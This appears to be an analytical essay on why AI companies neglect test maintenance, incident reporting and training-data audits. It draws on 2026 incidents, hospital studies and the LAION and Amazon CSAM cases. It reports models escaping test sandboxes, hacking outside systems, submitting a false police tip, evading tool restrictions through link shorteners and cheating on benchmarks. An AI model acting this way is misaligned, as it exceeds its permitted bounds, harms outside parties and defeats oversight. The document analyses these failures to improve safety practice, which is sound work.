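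That assessment supports the idea that Anthropic was overloaded. According to Rodriguez's summary for general readers, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If software helps to build environments but a person has to judge every flag, the queue of flags will grow even when nobody cuts the time for reviewing. Still, a company that can move 150 engineers from product work has some choice about how many people it assigns to checking, so the shortage was partly a matter of priorities.

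In the capability trap, skipping upkeep leaves less and less time for upkeep. This fits the messy code and the need to stop production to repair it. But Anthropic had been expanding its monitoring of training environments rather than cutting it, which fits less well. Managers in the trap tend to blame their staff and press for more output, whereas Anthropic stopped and rebuilt the process. The company noticed this problem within months, probably because a model that cheats is a worse product. The open internet connection did not visibly slow Anthropic's work, and no one noticed it until a competitor's disclosure prompted someone to look.

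The connection itself looks like an oversight. It was an unknown gap, so rewarding repairs to known gaps would not have closed it. Lack of capacity is also a poor explanation, at least for the first three incidents, because Anthropic found them within a day of starting to look. That search was easier than it would have been earlier, since in July the company knew from OpenAI's case what to look for. But checking whether a supposedly sealed machine can reach the internet is a small, dull job, and here each of two companies could assume that the other had done it, much as a product manager interviewed by Smith and colleagues trusted that coworkers had already approved a release.

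There is little evidence that unrewarded work was to blame. In its accounts of the spring and summer, Anthropic doesn't discuss how it pays or promotes the people who review environments. The best clue is the design of the freeze. While it lasted, owners could not put new environments into training, so they gave up little by repairing old ones. Afterwards, an environment that had failed review could not return to training until it was repaired, so its owner had a reason to repair it. In the multitask model's terms, Anthropic removed the competing task for a month and then attached a reward to the neglected one. It also gave staff new software, new rules and more time, so we can't tell from the repairs which change mattered.

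Other companies have had similar incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. It argues that the weak point is the supply of evaluations, since one partner built all four tests in Anthropic's case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 METR report, for which Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied internal models. The report documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. That count shows that the behaviour is widespread, but it does not measure how well each company maintains its tests.

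OpenAI's case is the clearest contrast. Its executives had already answered two employees' warnings about missing monitoring, so they knew about at least part of the weakness. Independent investigators also reported on the attack sooner. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which came out on 26 August. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They focused more on what the agents did and why than on why the company had left the gap open.

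Even that investigation did not reveal everything. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German-language wiki and several other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters made it public, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

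## Why do incidents and near misses go unrecorded?

Nobody logged Anthropic's break-ins before July 2026 because nobody had noticed them. A company learns from an event only if someone notices it, reports it, classifies it, finds the cause, fixes the cause and checks that the fix worked. This process can stop at any step, often because the employee who would have to act has something more rewarding to do.

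### Noticing

A smaller event from the same summer took 72 days to come to light. On 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page that collected information about unsolved murders. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model filled in the form, falsely writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

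According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered its model's tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Only nine of the 81 days it took to detect and report the tip came after the discovery, so a rule requiring staff to report at once would have shortened the delay very little.

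Staff have little reason to look for incidents and near misses. The person who runs a bulk test wants the overall result, and reading individual transcripts takes time away from the next task. The reader has nothing to show for the effort if the transcripts are fine, and will probably have to explain any problem they find to other people.

Some misbehaviour also looks like success. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which the company published on 9 October, lists four kinds of behaviour:

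- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Most of these incidents are what Anthropic calls "persistence", according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). When a restriction keeps the model from completing a task, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. An employee who sees only the finished task has no reason to suspect anything, whereas a failed task might have led them to investigate.

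Software can detect some incidents and near misses. Anthropic now runs a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also ran monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found several wrong settings that models had made use of. These were near misses, since none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

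### Reporting

Suppose a coding agent overwrites an engineer's files, and the engineer restores them from a saved copy in five minutes. A report would take half an hour, and the engineer's problem is already solved, so the engineer doesn't write one. If the same thing happens to 20 engineers, they lose 100 minutes in total, and nobody else knows that the agent has a fault. Each engineer's choice is sensible, but the agent may later overwrite files that have no copy.

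Paperwork is unpopular in responsible AI work too. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people from 13 companies about what makes firms take responsible AI seriously. Seven said people see the work as grunt work. One offered to reduce compliance paperwork for teams that could show they were addressing responsible AI concerns, which would only be a reward if people disliked the forms.

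The best figures on how much goes unreported come from hospitals. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the US health department's Office of Inspector General had doctors and nurses review patient records for signs of harm. The records came from a random sample of patients in Medicare, the government insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. The Office then asked the hospitals which of the harmful events their reporting systems had captured. All 189 hospitals that answered had such a system.

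| Stage | Number of events |
|---|---|
| Reviewers found harm, and the hospital answered questions about it | 293 |
| The hospital's reporting system captured the event | 40 |
| The hospital investigated | 28 |
| The hospital changed a policy | 5 |

The systems therefore captured about 14% of the harm. Severity made little difference, because staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the questions were asked two years after the events and some hospitals may have been reluctant to hand over records that could expose them to lawsuits.

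Hospital administrators gave two main explanations. They thought staff hadn't seen 62% of all the events as something to report, for example because nobody had made an obvious mistake or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a type that staff usually reported but hadn't this time, and the administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would file the report.

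If staff had filed all the reports in the second group, the share captured would have risen from 14% to 38%. More time or a reward for reporting might have helped with those reports. Most of the missing reports were in the first group, where staff needed to know what counted. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, and hospital safety campaigns often cover falls. They reported only one of 17 events involving catheters, which are a common cause of harm. These explanations are administrators' guesses, though, and busy staff may find it convenient to say they didn't realise an event counted.

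The watchdog repeated the exercise for patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, from 2025, found that hospitals had captured about half of the harm events. The new study also counted events that hospitals had picked up through other surveillance systems, so the result doesn't mean that staff had become much better at reporting. These systems included reviews of medical records and real-time patient monitoring, which don't depend on a nurse finding time to fill in a form. Record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and monitoring flagged 40%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

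AI companies are well placed to copy this, since transcripts are similar to medical records but are created automatically. But finding more events doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on them. Of the 48 captured events for which the watchdog had enough information, hospitals had investigated only 17.

### Blame and lawsuits

The person best placed to report an event often helped cause it. In Philadelphia, anyone giving a full account has to report that whoever wrote the test's instructions left out a rule about forms. The company benefits from knowing this, but the writer gains very little from reporting it and may have to discuss the omission at the next performance review.

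The company also has reason to hesitate, because a lawsuit could expose what it records. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Wang, Datta and Dickerson conclude that companies fear any publicity that might lead to a lawsuit, however frivolous, because of what the other side might find. One of their interviewees said that even a weak lawsuit, if it reached discovery, "could lead to embarrassing things being uncovered".

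This is limited evidence about incident logs, because the interviewee was talking about embarrassing material in general, the interviewees mostly worked on fairness and bias, and the researchers found them through personal contacts, social media and referrals. Evidence from other industries is more direct. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) reviewed nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They found that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if the law protected those reports from legal discovery. This is a stated intention, and physicians with that protection might still be too busy to report. Wei and Heim also say that firms afraid of litigation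 may deliberately keep fewer records.

AI companies have some grounds for this fear. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Before the attack, two OpenAI employees sent an email warning that nobody was monitoring a test properly, which is the kind of evidence a plaintiff would hope to find. But a company with an empty log can't easily show that it reacted quickly and responsibly, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a damaging record is worse than no record.

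### Classifying

After an event is reported, someone has to decide how serious it was. A high rating brings meetings, calls to the people affected and perhaps a delayed release, while a low one lets everyone return to work. If the person choosing the rating is on the team whose release would slip, they will be tempted to rate the event low. Wei and Heim describe American car makers doing something similar on a larger scale. When the road safety regulator's rules were vague about which documents they had to hand over, manufacturers denied that problems were safety-related. In one case, the manufacturer later issued a voluntary recall for the same problems.

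The false tip is hard to classify, even for someone with no reason to play it down. It could be called a near miss because the police website marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. But Anthropic also counts it among the sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted, which makes it an incident because Claude acted outside its permitted bounds. The company described the real-world impact of these cases as minimal, and much less severe than that of the break-ins. The police also considered what might have happened, and wrote of grieving families and of investigators trying to find answers.

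Both descriptions are fair. But police officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so nobody outside the department can tell whether a good filter or luck stopped it. A log that rates events only by outcome would give this one low priority either way, and a later tip that got through would look like a new kind of problem.

### Finding the cause, fixing it and checking the fix

An investigation can take days of work from people who have other jobs, and the best result is that something doesn't happen again. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events in the 2012 study, but only five led to a policy change. Some harm is unavoidable, so not every event should lead to one. But the staff responsible for patient safety also had no access to the information on a quarter of the reported events.

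The cause a team names also affects how disruptive the fix is. If the team blames the false tip on a missing rule about forms, someone can add a sentence to the instructions and close the case that day. If it blames the decision to let a model act on live websites chosen at random, the fix will inconvenience everyone who uses such tests. Anthropic went further than the narrow fix, ending the automated testing process and adding a validation step for future tests, according to the police. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company also restricted some types of internet access for models during testing.

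Checking the fix probably brings the least reward. Here, somebody would have to point a model at a harmless copy of a sensitive form and see whether the new validation step stops it. The test would either confirm what everyone already believed or reopen a problem that colleagues considered solved.

### What the companies and public databases record

Anthropic publishes a report on each new model and a risk report every three to six months. It presents the October account as part of an effort to publish separate reports on its models' behaviour more often. The account doesn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gives less detail about each case for the same reason. The company briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. (On the same day, the Trump administration said it was now requiring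 AI companies to notify affected parties.)

OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, according to Anderson. An outsider can't use six reports from one company and four categories from another to compare their safety without also knowing how many events each company found, how hard it looked and which events it chose to leave out.

Customers could supply some of the missing information, but Wei and Heim note that not all developers have a way for users to report harm, and that existing forms don't always include a question about what harm occurred.

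Several public databases run outside AI companies are meant to record incidents that would otherwise go unrecorded. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. Members of the public submit events, and the people who run the databases decide which to publish. Wei and Heim think the databases are a good first step, but that they lack industry support and often lack the information needed to learn from an accident. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, whereas the American directory of dam incidents contains material from federal programmes, dam engineers and professional organisations.

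A database that depends on outsiders can include only incidents they know about. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, so no public database could have listed it before October. This limit also means nobody can say what share of AI incidents the databases cover. The hospital studies could calculate a share only because reviewers checked patients' records, and AI companies don't release their transcripts.

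Even recorded incidents are hard to count. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, covers break-ins at three organisations, so the total depends on whether one counts entries or victims.

The databases also help some staff persuade their managers. Several of Wang, Datta and Dickerson's interviewees kept a list of other companies' public failures for this purpose, and one called this "the most effective thing". A few said the AI Incident Database helped. An engineer who wants time to fix a fault may persuade a manager more easily by citing a competitor's disaster than by reporting a near miss of their own.

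### A longer log looks worse

Suppose one company has 100 events in a year and logs half of them, while another has 300 and logs 14%, the share that hospitals captured in 2012. The first company's log has 50 entries and the second's has 42. A journalist, customer or board member who compares the totals will conclude that the second company is slightly safer, although it has three times as many events. If the first company improves its monitoring and logs 90 of its 100 events, its safety will seem to have got much worse.

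In interviews with the inspector general's staff, 10 of 34 hospital administrators also said that their data could be hard to interpret, because a rise in reports could mean more harm or better reporting. A manager who wants the numbers to look good therefore has a reason to discourage reports, and can do so without being dishonest by making the form longer.

A company can look for gaps in its records by comparing how many near misses and harmful events it has logged. Serious harm is harder to overlook, so a company that records ten harmful events and no near misses is probably missing the near misses. A healthy ratio is hard to specify. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm, or between four and five for each one that did. Another estimate they cite is that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Because these figures are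 so far apart, an unusual ratio is only a reason to ask questions. A set ratio would also be a poor target, since staff could meet it by logging trivial events.

The inspector general's method is harder to manipulate. Reviewers could read a random sample of transcripts, note every event they find and check how many are already in the log. If they find 20 and 15 of those are in the log, the company is logging about 75% of events. If companies published that share next to the total, logging more would make them look better. The method would work for common near misses, but a random sample would probably miss events as rare as Anthropic's break-ins.

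### Protected reporting and blameless reviews

The usual model for protecting people who report is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots, had the system set up in 1975 and involved the industry early in its design. NASA, which has no power over airlines or pilots, runs it and removes details that would identify the reporter. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use a report in enforcement action, so pilots can admit mistakes without giving the regulator evidence against them.

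The system has received more than two million reports, roughly 40,000 a year, and has revealed information that was not available elsewhere. This is good evidence that people will report when they feel safe doing so. Because the reports are voluntary, they can't be used to measure how often each kind of problem occurs. The system's effect on accidents is also hard to separate from the effects of the many other improvements in aviation since 1975.

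Protection alone isn't enough. American railways have a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be much more willing to join. Competition makes developers reluctant to share the technical details others would need in order to learn from an accident. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions as partners, and the AI industry has almost no unions. A close, friendly relationship between the government and a few AI companies might also make the government too lenient.

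Blameless reviews, like Google's post-mortems, make it less risky for employees to admit a mistake, but they don't give anyone more time to write the report. According to Wei and Heim, safety researchers agree that companies and governments shouldn't punish people for reporting their own near misses, because nobody was harmed. This agreement is some evidence in favor of blameless reviews, but a comparison of how many events staff reported before and after a company adopted them would be more convincing.

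Blameless reporting can also protect people who deserve some blame. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely manage both to help people learn and to hold someone responsible, because people speak less freely when their reports can have consequences. They suggest that separate systems may be necessary. A company could let the engineer who forgot the rule about forms say so without penalty, and use a different process for a manager who received five such reports and did nothing.

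## Why are training datasets seldom audited?

Sampling misses rare problems in training data just as it does in transcripts, and there is far more data to check. A company may train a model on billions of web pages or images that nobody there has looked at. Researchers at Knowing Machines investigated one of these collections and found that few people ever look at the data. Staff have even less reason to audit a dataset than to repair a test, because an auditor doesn't know in advance whether there is anything to find.

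### How an audit works

Auditors can start by reading a random sample. If a share *p* of the items is harmful, the chance that *n* random items are all harmless is *(1 − p)ⁿ*, or about *e^(−np)* when *p* is small, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. An auditor who finds nothing harmful in *n* random items can therefore be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about *3/n*. After 10,000 harmless items, that limit is 0.03%, so a dataset of a billion items could still contain up to about 300,000 harmful ones.

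Sampling therefore works for common problems. If 1% of the items contain somebody's phone number, a sample of 300 will probably include at least one. For rare problems, auditors need software that checks every item. One method uses hashes, short codes computed from files. Identical files have identical hashes, so an auditor can search for known illegal images without opening them. This search misses new images and, with the simplest hashes, altered copies of old ones. A classifier, a model that estimates how likely an item is to be harmful, can catch new material but makes more mistakes.

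People then have to check the software. *3DCodeFactory* (2026), a paper on training models to build 3D scenes with code, compares its filter's choices with those of human reviewers. About 87% of the items the filter rejected were defective, and it caught about 91% of all defective items. In *RSIGame* (2026), researchers removed names, passwords and internal addresses from the training data they released, then planted fake leaks to test whether the cleaning program removed them all. They also ran a second scanner, written independently of the first.

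Tracing sources and licences is slower. The website where a program found a photograph may have copied it from somewhere else, so an auditor has to look for the original owner and then for the terms of use. In a dataset of billions of items, auditors can do this only for a sample or for the largest sources. The auditor then writes up the findings, and somebody removes the bad items.

When an audit finds bad data before training, the company can just delete it. If the audit comes after training, managers have to choose between an expensive retraining and keeping a model they know has a problem, so a manager who suspects a problem has a reason not to audit the data.

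### Who gets credit for data work?

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is the classic study of neglected data work. In 2020 the researchers interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, who worked on problems such as detecting cancer and assessing loans. They were looking for "data cascades", in which a problem with the data causes a series of worse problems later. For example, developers trained models on clean images to detect eye disease, and the models failed when real images had specks of dust on them.

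Ninety-two percent of the practitioners had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two or three years to appear, and a similar delay misleads managers in the capability trap. Interviewees said that improvements to data were hard to track and seldom rewarded, while work on models led to publications, citations and jobs. Clients and funders were also reluctant to pay for good data.

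The 92% figure is less striking than it sounds, because the definition is broad and almost anyone who has worked with real data for years will remember a serious problem. The study also provides little evidence about leading AI companies. It traced cascades to conflicting rewards for 32.1% of interviewees, but for only two of the 16 in the United States. That category mostly concerns conflicts between developers and the partners who collect their data, so it doesn't measure how employers treat their own staff.

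Some data work has since become easier to reward. *3DCodeFactory* trained the same model on filtered data and on a random sample of unfiltered data. The model scored 70.13 on a test of 3D work with the filtered data and 63.86 with the unfiltered data. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) discarded 867 of 3,928 programming problems at a single stage of checking. An engineer who does this work gets a better model and perhaps a paper. Finding private information, unlicensed books or illegal images usually brings no such gain. The complaint that nobody values data work now seems too broad, since it applies only to checks that don't improve the model.

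### LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, publishes open datasets for AI research. Its LAION-5B dataset contained links to more than 5.8 billion images on the public web and their captions. LAION had filtered the data for illegal content but still advised against using the dataset for finished commercial products. In its release announcement, LAION also argued that an open dataset would let outsiders find dangers that might go unnoticed in a closed one.

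Outsiders found some problems with these datasets. By 2023, researchers had criticised their "dubious curation", as Hendrix (2023) notes in an interview with David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory. In March 2023, after Nicholas Carlini and others studied how attackers could insert false images into such datasets, LAION computed hashes for its images. That September, another researcher told Thiel that keywords in a public dataset suggested it contained child sexual abuse material, according to Fortune (2023).

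Thiel published the results in December 2023 as *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The report identified 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, and outside checks confirmed 1,008.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December. LAION (2024) later complained that it had heard about the findings from the press only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. With earlier notice, it could have acted sooner.

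For the clean-up, LAION compared its hashes from March 2023 with lists from other organisations. A Canadian child-protection centre supplied 14 million hashes, which matched 1,129 links. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplied 2.2 million, which matched only 18. Thiel's list of 3,114 matched 1,714. After allowing for overlaps, LAION removed 2,236 links and released the cleaned dataset in August 2024. It estimates that more than half of those links were already dead and calls 2,236 an upper bound, though that holds only for images these organisations already knew about.

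### Why did outsiders find it first?

Random sampling would not have helped LAION much. The 2,236 links were about one in 2.6 million, so its makers would have had to check about 7.8 million images for a 95% chance of finding one. At one second per image, that would take one person about 270 eight-hour days.

LAION's volunteers could have narrowed their search, because LAION's own classifier gave the overwhelming majority of the matched images a score above 0.99 for being unsafe. In the clean-up, LAION removed about 65 million images that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious words in their captions. If nearly all the 2,236 links were in that group, there was one for every 29,000 images, and a sample of about 87,000 would probably have included one. But possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so the volunteers couldn't simply download them and look. They needed hash lists that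 included these images. LAION already had a partnership with the Internet Watch Foundation, but the foundation's list alone would have caught at most 18 of the links.

Thiel's own explanation is inexperience. Thiel told Fortune that the dataset's makers seemed to be enthusiasts who knew little about safety measures, and that child safety "is not an issue people necessarily think about when starting their projects."

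Incentives probably mattered too. LAION's reputation came from publishing a huge, open dataset, and finding this sort of material would have delayed publication. Thiel's job was to find it, and doing so produced a report that newspapers covered. The companies that trained models on the data had a reason to audit it, but one audit would have helped every user, so each company could hope that another would pay for it.

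Thiel could do the work only because the dataset was public. Outsiders can't check a company's private data in the same way, even where laws now require a summary of it. The LAION case therefore somewhat supports LAION's argument about openness, but it is little evidence of whether closed datasets are cleaner.

### What happened to the models?

Cleaning a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on LAION's data, and an older version of the generator remained easy to download for eight months after Thiel's report. In August 2024, when LAION released its cleaned dataset, Thiel called for the withdrawal of the "tainted models", and the company Runway removed that version from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

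People who had already downloaded it still had their copies. In a case study that the Partnership on AI (2024) published that November, the child-safety non-profit Thorn reported that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to produce abuse imagery in dark-web communities.

The illegal images were probably only part of the cause. Thorn also points out that the model learned from both explicit images of adults and harmless images of children, and that offenders train it further. An audit that removed every illegal image would not have fixed either problem.

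One response is to remove all images of children from the training data, so that the model never learns to draw them. Cretu and seven colleagues (2025) tested this with a harmless stand-in, pictures of children wearing glasses. They found that existing tools can't detect every child in a dataset. Even when only a small percentage of the images remained, some prompts could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses, in only a few more attempts than with an unfiltered model.

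### Amazon's discovery

In 2025, Amazon scanned its AI training data and reported hundreds of thousands of suspected child abuse images to America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that Amazon removed them before training, when removal takes little effort. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying it deliberately used an over-inclusive threshold. Such a threshold flags many innocent files, so nobody outside Amazon knows how many of the images were illegal.

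Amazon got little credit for checking its training data. It made 380,000 reports in the first half of the year, all from comparing that data with known material, according to Stanford CIS, a university centre for law and the internet. But the reporting form had a box marked "Generative AI", and a New York Times article left the impression that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. When the real explanation came out, the headlines were about how much illegal material Amazon had, and, as with incident logs, a rival that never checked would have had nothing to report.

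Some of the criticism of Amazon's reports of child sexual abuse images in its AI training data was fair. Amazon said only that the images came from external sources and that it couldn't give further details. A child-safety organisation called the reports "inactionable", according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Finding and deleting the images protected Amazon's models, while a record of each image's source would mainly have helped the police and the victims. Amazon may not have kept such a record, but it also had much less to gain from that part of the audit.

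### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did publicise its data work. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model was getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had deliberately trained it to hack. Staff traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the training environments. They removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

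Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test. The model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed weakness, and it has to find a way to run any code it likes. It gets three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese report on the November release of the weights, give these results:

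| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3, a rival open model | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and a model that solves four in five of these tasks is still dangerous if misused. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing an open model that could hack better than any existing one. K3.1 Pro came second to DeepSeek's model on this test, and would have beaten it without the removal. Outsiders can test the released model, but they can't compare it with the version from before the removal, because Moonshot didn't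 release that one.

Moonshot had several reasons to want people to notice. British and American government institutes had already tested K3's hacking ability, as The Decoder reported, so a worrying result for K3.1 Pro would probably have come out anyway. K3 had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips. The company was also considering a Hong Kong stock listing after raising money at a valuation of about $50 billion, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). China proposed export controls on hacking tools only a week before the launch, probably too late to explain a decision about training data.

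Moonshot also gave up fairly little. It lost points on a skill it wasn't advertising, while K3.1 Pro scored less than a point behind the leader on the programming test that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* put first. The company could have removed the data quietly, so visibility explains its decision to publish the comparison better than its decision to remove the data. It may also have been sincerely worried about releasing a model it could never recall.

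In this case, unlike in most audits, the problem in the data showed up in a score that staff were already watching. Private letters, unlicensed books and abuse images don't raise or lower any score that AI companies usually publish. Moonshot was open about its hacking data but seems to have disclosed little about the rest. NVIDIA's information page for K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based, doesn't name specific pretraining datasets or describe how Moonshot collected or labelled them, because Moonshot had not disclosed either.

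## What can a company change from the inside?

Unlike Moonshot's hacking data, most upkeep doesn't affect a score that staff already watch. A company that wants it done therefore has to change something else, such as how much time people have for it, what must be in order before a release, or what managers count in performance reviews. It can also try giving the work to AI agents.

### Reserved time

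Google wants its service engineers to spend less than half their time on toil, or repetitive operations work, and the rest on projects with lasting value. According to Google, unchecked toil tends to expand until it fills everybody's week.

In Google's surveys, engineers spent about 33% of their time on toil, which Google considers well below its cap. But in a six-person team each engineer is on call for two weeks out of six, so the rota alone would account for roughly that share. Some engineers reported 80%, so the cap doesn't protect everyone.

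A cap also depends on knowing how much toil there is. Harvieux (2020), in *Identifying and tracking toil using SRE principles*, points out that toil often arrives as a text message or an email that someone deals with without anybody else noticing.

An AI company would have to set a minimum for upkeep, such as one day in ten that nobody may spend on a launch. Google's cap protects projects from interruptions, but a project can be a new feature just as easily as a repaired test. Reserving time for upkeep means that repairs no longer compete with features for those hours, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to use them well. The time is also easy to take away, since upkeep is among the first things people give up under pressure, as Repenning and Sterman found.

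### Error budgets

An error budget gives the people who want to launch a reason not to neglect reliability work. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out the rules for an imaginary game service at Google. The service aims to answer 99.9% of requests correctly, and the other 0.1% is its budget. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, it can fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more, the team halts all releases, except for top-priority and security fixes, until the service is back within its target.

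Suppose the service normally fails 500 requests every four weeks, and one faulty release causes another 600 failures in a day. The total of 1,100 exceeds the budget, so releases stop for about four weeks, until the bad day drops out of the rolling four-week count. The 600 failures also use more than a fifth of the budget, so the team has to write a post-mortem with at least one top-priority repair.

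A product manager who wants to launch next month now has a reason to care about reliability this month. In the multitask model's terms, the payoff from the measured task now depends on doing the neglected one. Thurgood says the policy gives teams permission to concentrate on reliability when the data show a need for it, and isn't a punishment.

Google Cloud (2018) concedes that freezing releases for a month after one outage may not be acceptable in practice, and suggests releasing far less often instead. Another Google Cloud article describes graded steps: automatic alerts, then a request for the developers' help, and a block on releases only when the budget is gone and nobody has found the cause. All of this evidence comes from Google, and Thurgood's policy is a template that reports no results, so the evidence explains the mechanism better than it proves that the mechanism works.

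Error budgets are harder to apply to safety tests. Computers count failed requests automatically, but a broken grader is counted only if someone reports it. If a company allowed ten known faults at release, whoever found the eleventh would have a strong reason not to report it. People with no stake in the launch would have to do the counting, for example by rechecking a random sample of tasks before each release.

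### Owners and expiry dates

A company can give every test and dataset a named owner and an expiry date, after which it no longer counts as evidence. If the test for hacking ability expires in March and the release is in April, the release team has to get the test renewed or go without that evidence. Naming an owner also lets managers trace a missed repair to the person responsible, which matters because bonuses seem to do less damage to work that managers can trace.

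A test should probably expire whenever a much stronger model arrives, and the calendar probably matters less. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined successful attempts at several public tests to check whether the agent had really done the task. On 49 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro that all the compared Anthropic models had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 24% and the later Claude Fable 5 on 73%. The rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1, on a smaller set of tasks. The researchers didn't equalise the set-ups, so the models may not account for the whole difference. Still, finding that one model didn't cheat on a test is weak evidence that the next one won't.

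An expiry rule gives teams a new way to cheat, by letting an awkward test lapse. To prevent this, the company has to require a valid test for each danger as well as ban expired tests.

Dropping a check can also be sensible. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company used to examine a sample of its later-stage training data and rewards for conflicts with the principles it wants Claude to follow. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later run again flagged nothing. Stopping was a reasonable way to save resources, but a check that finds nothing may be either redundant or unable to detect the problems it looks for. Planting a few known faults would help to tell which.

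Nobody seems to have measured whether expiry dates improve safety tests, but the roadmap offers some evidence on deadlines in general. Anthropic publishes dated goals because it hopes they will work as a "forcing function" across departments. In May 2026 it publicly moved one security deadline from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that it had reassigned the staff to a broader security goal. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the delayed goal but had put little work into the physical security controls.

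### Release gates

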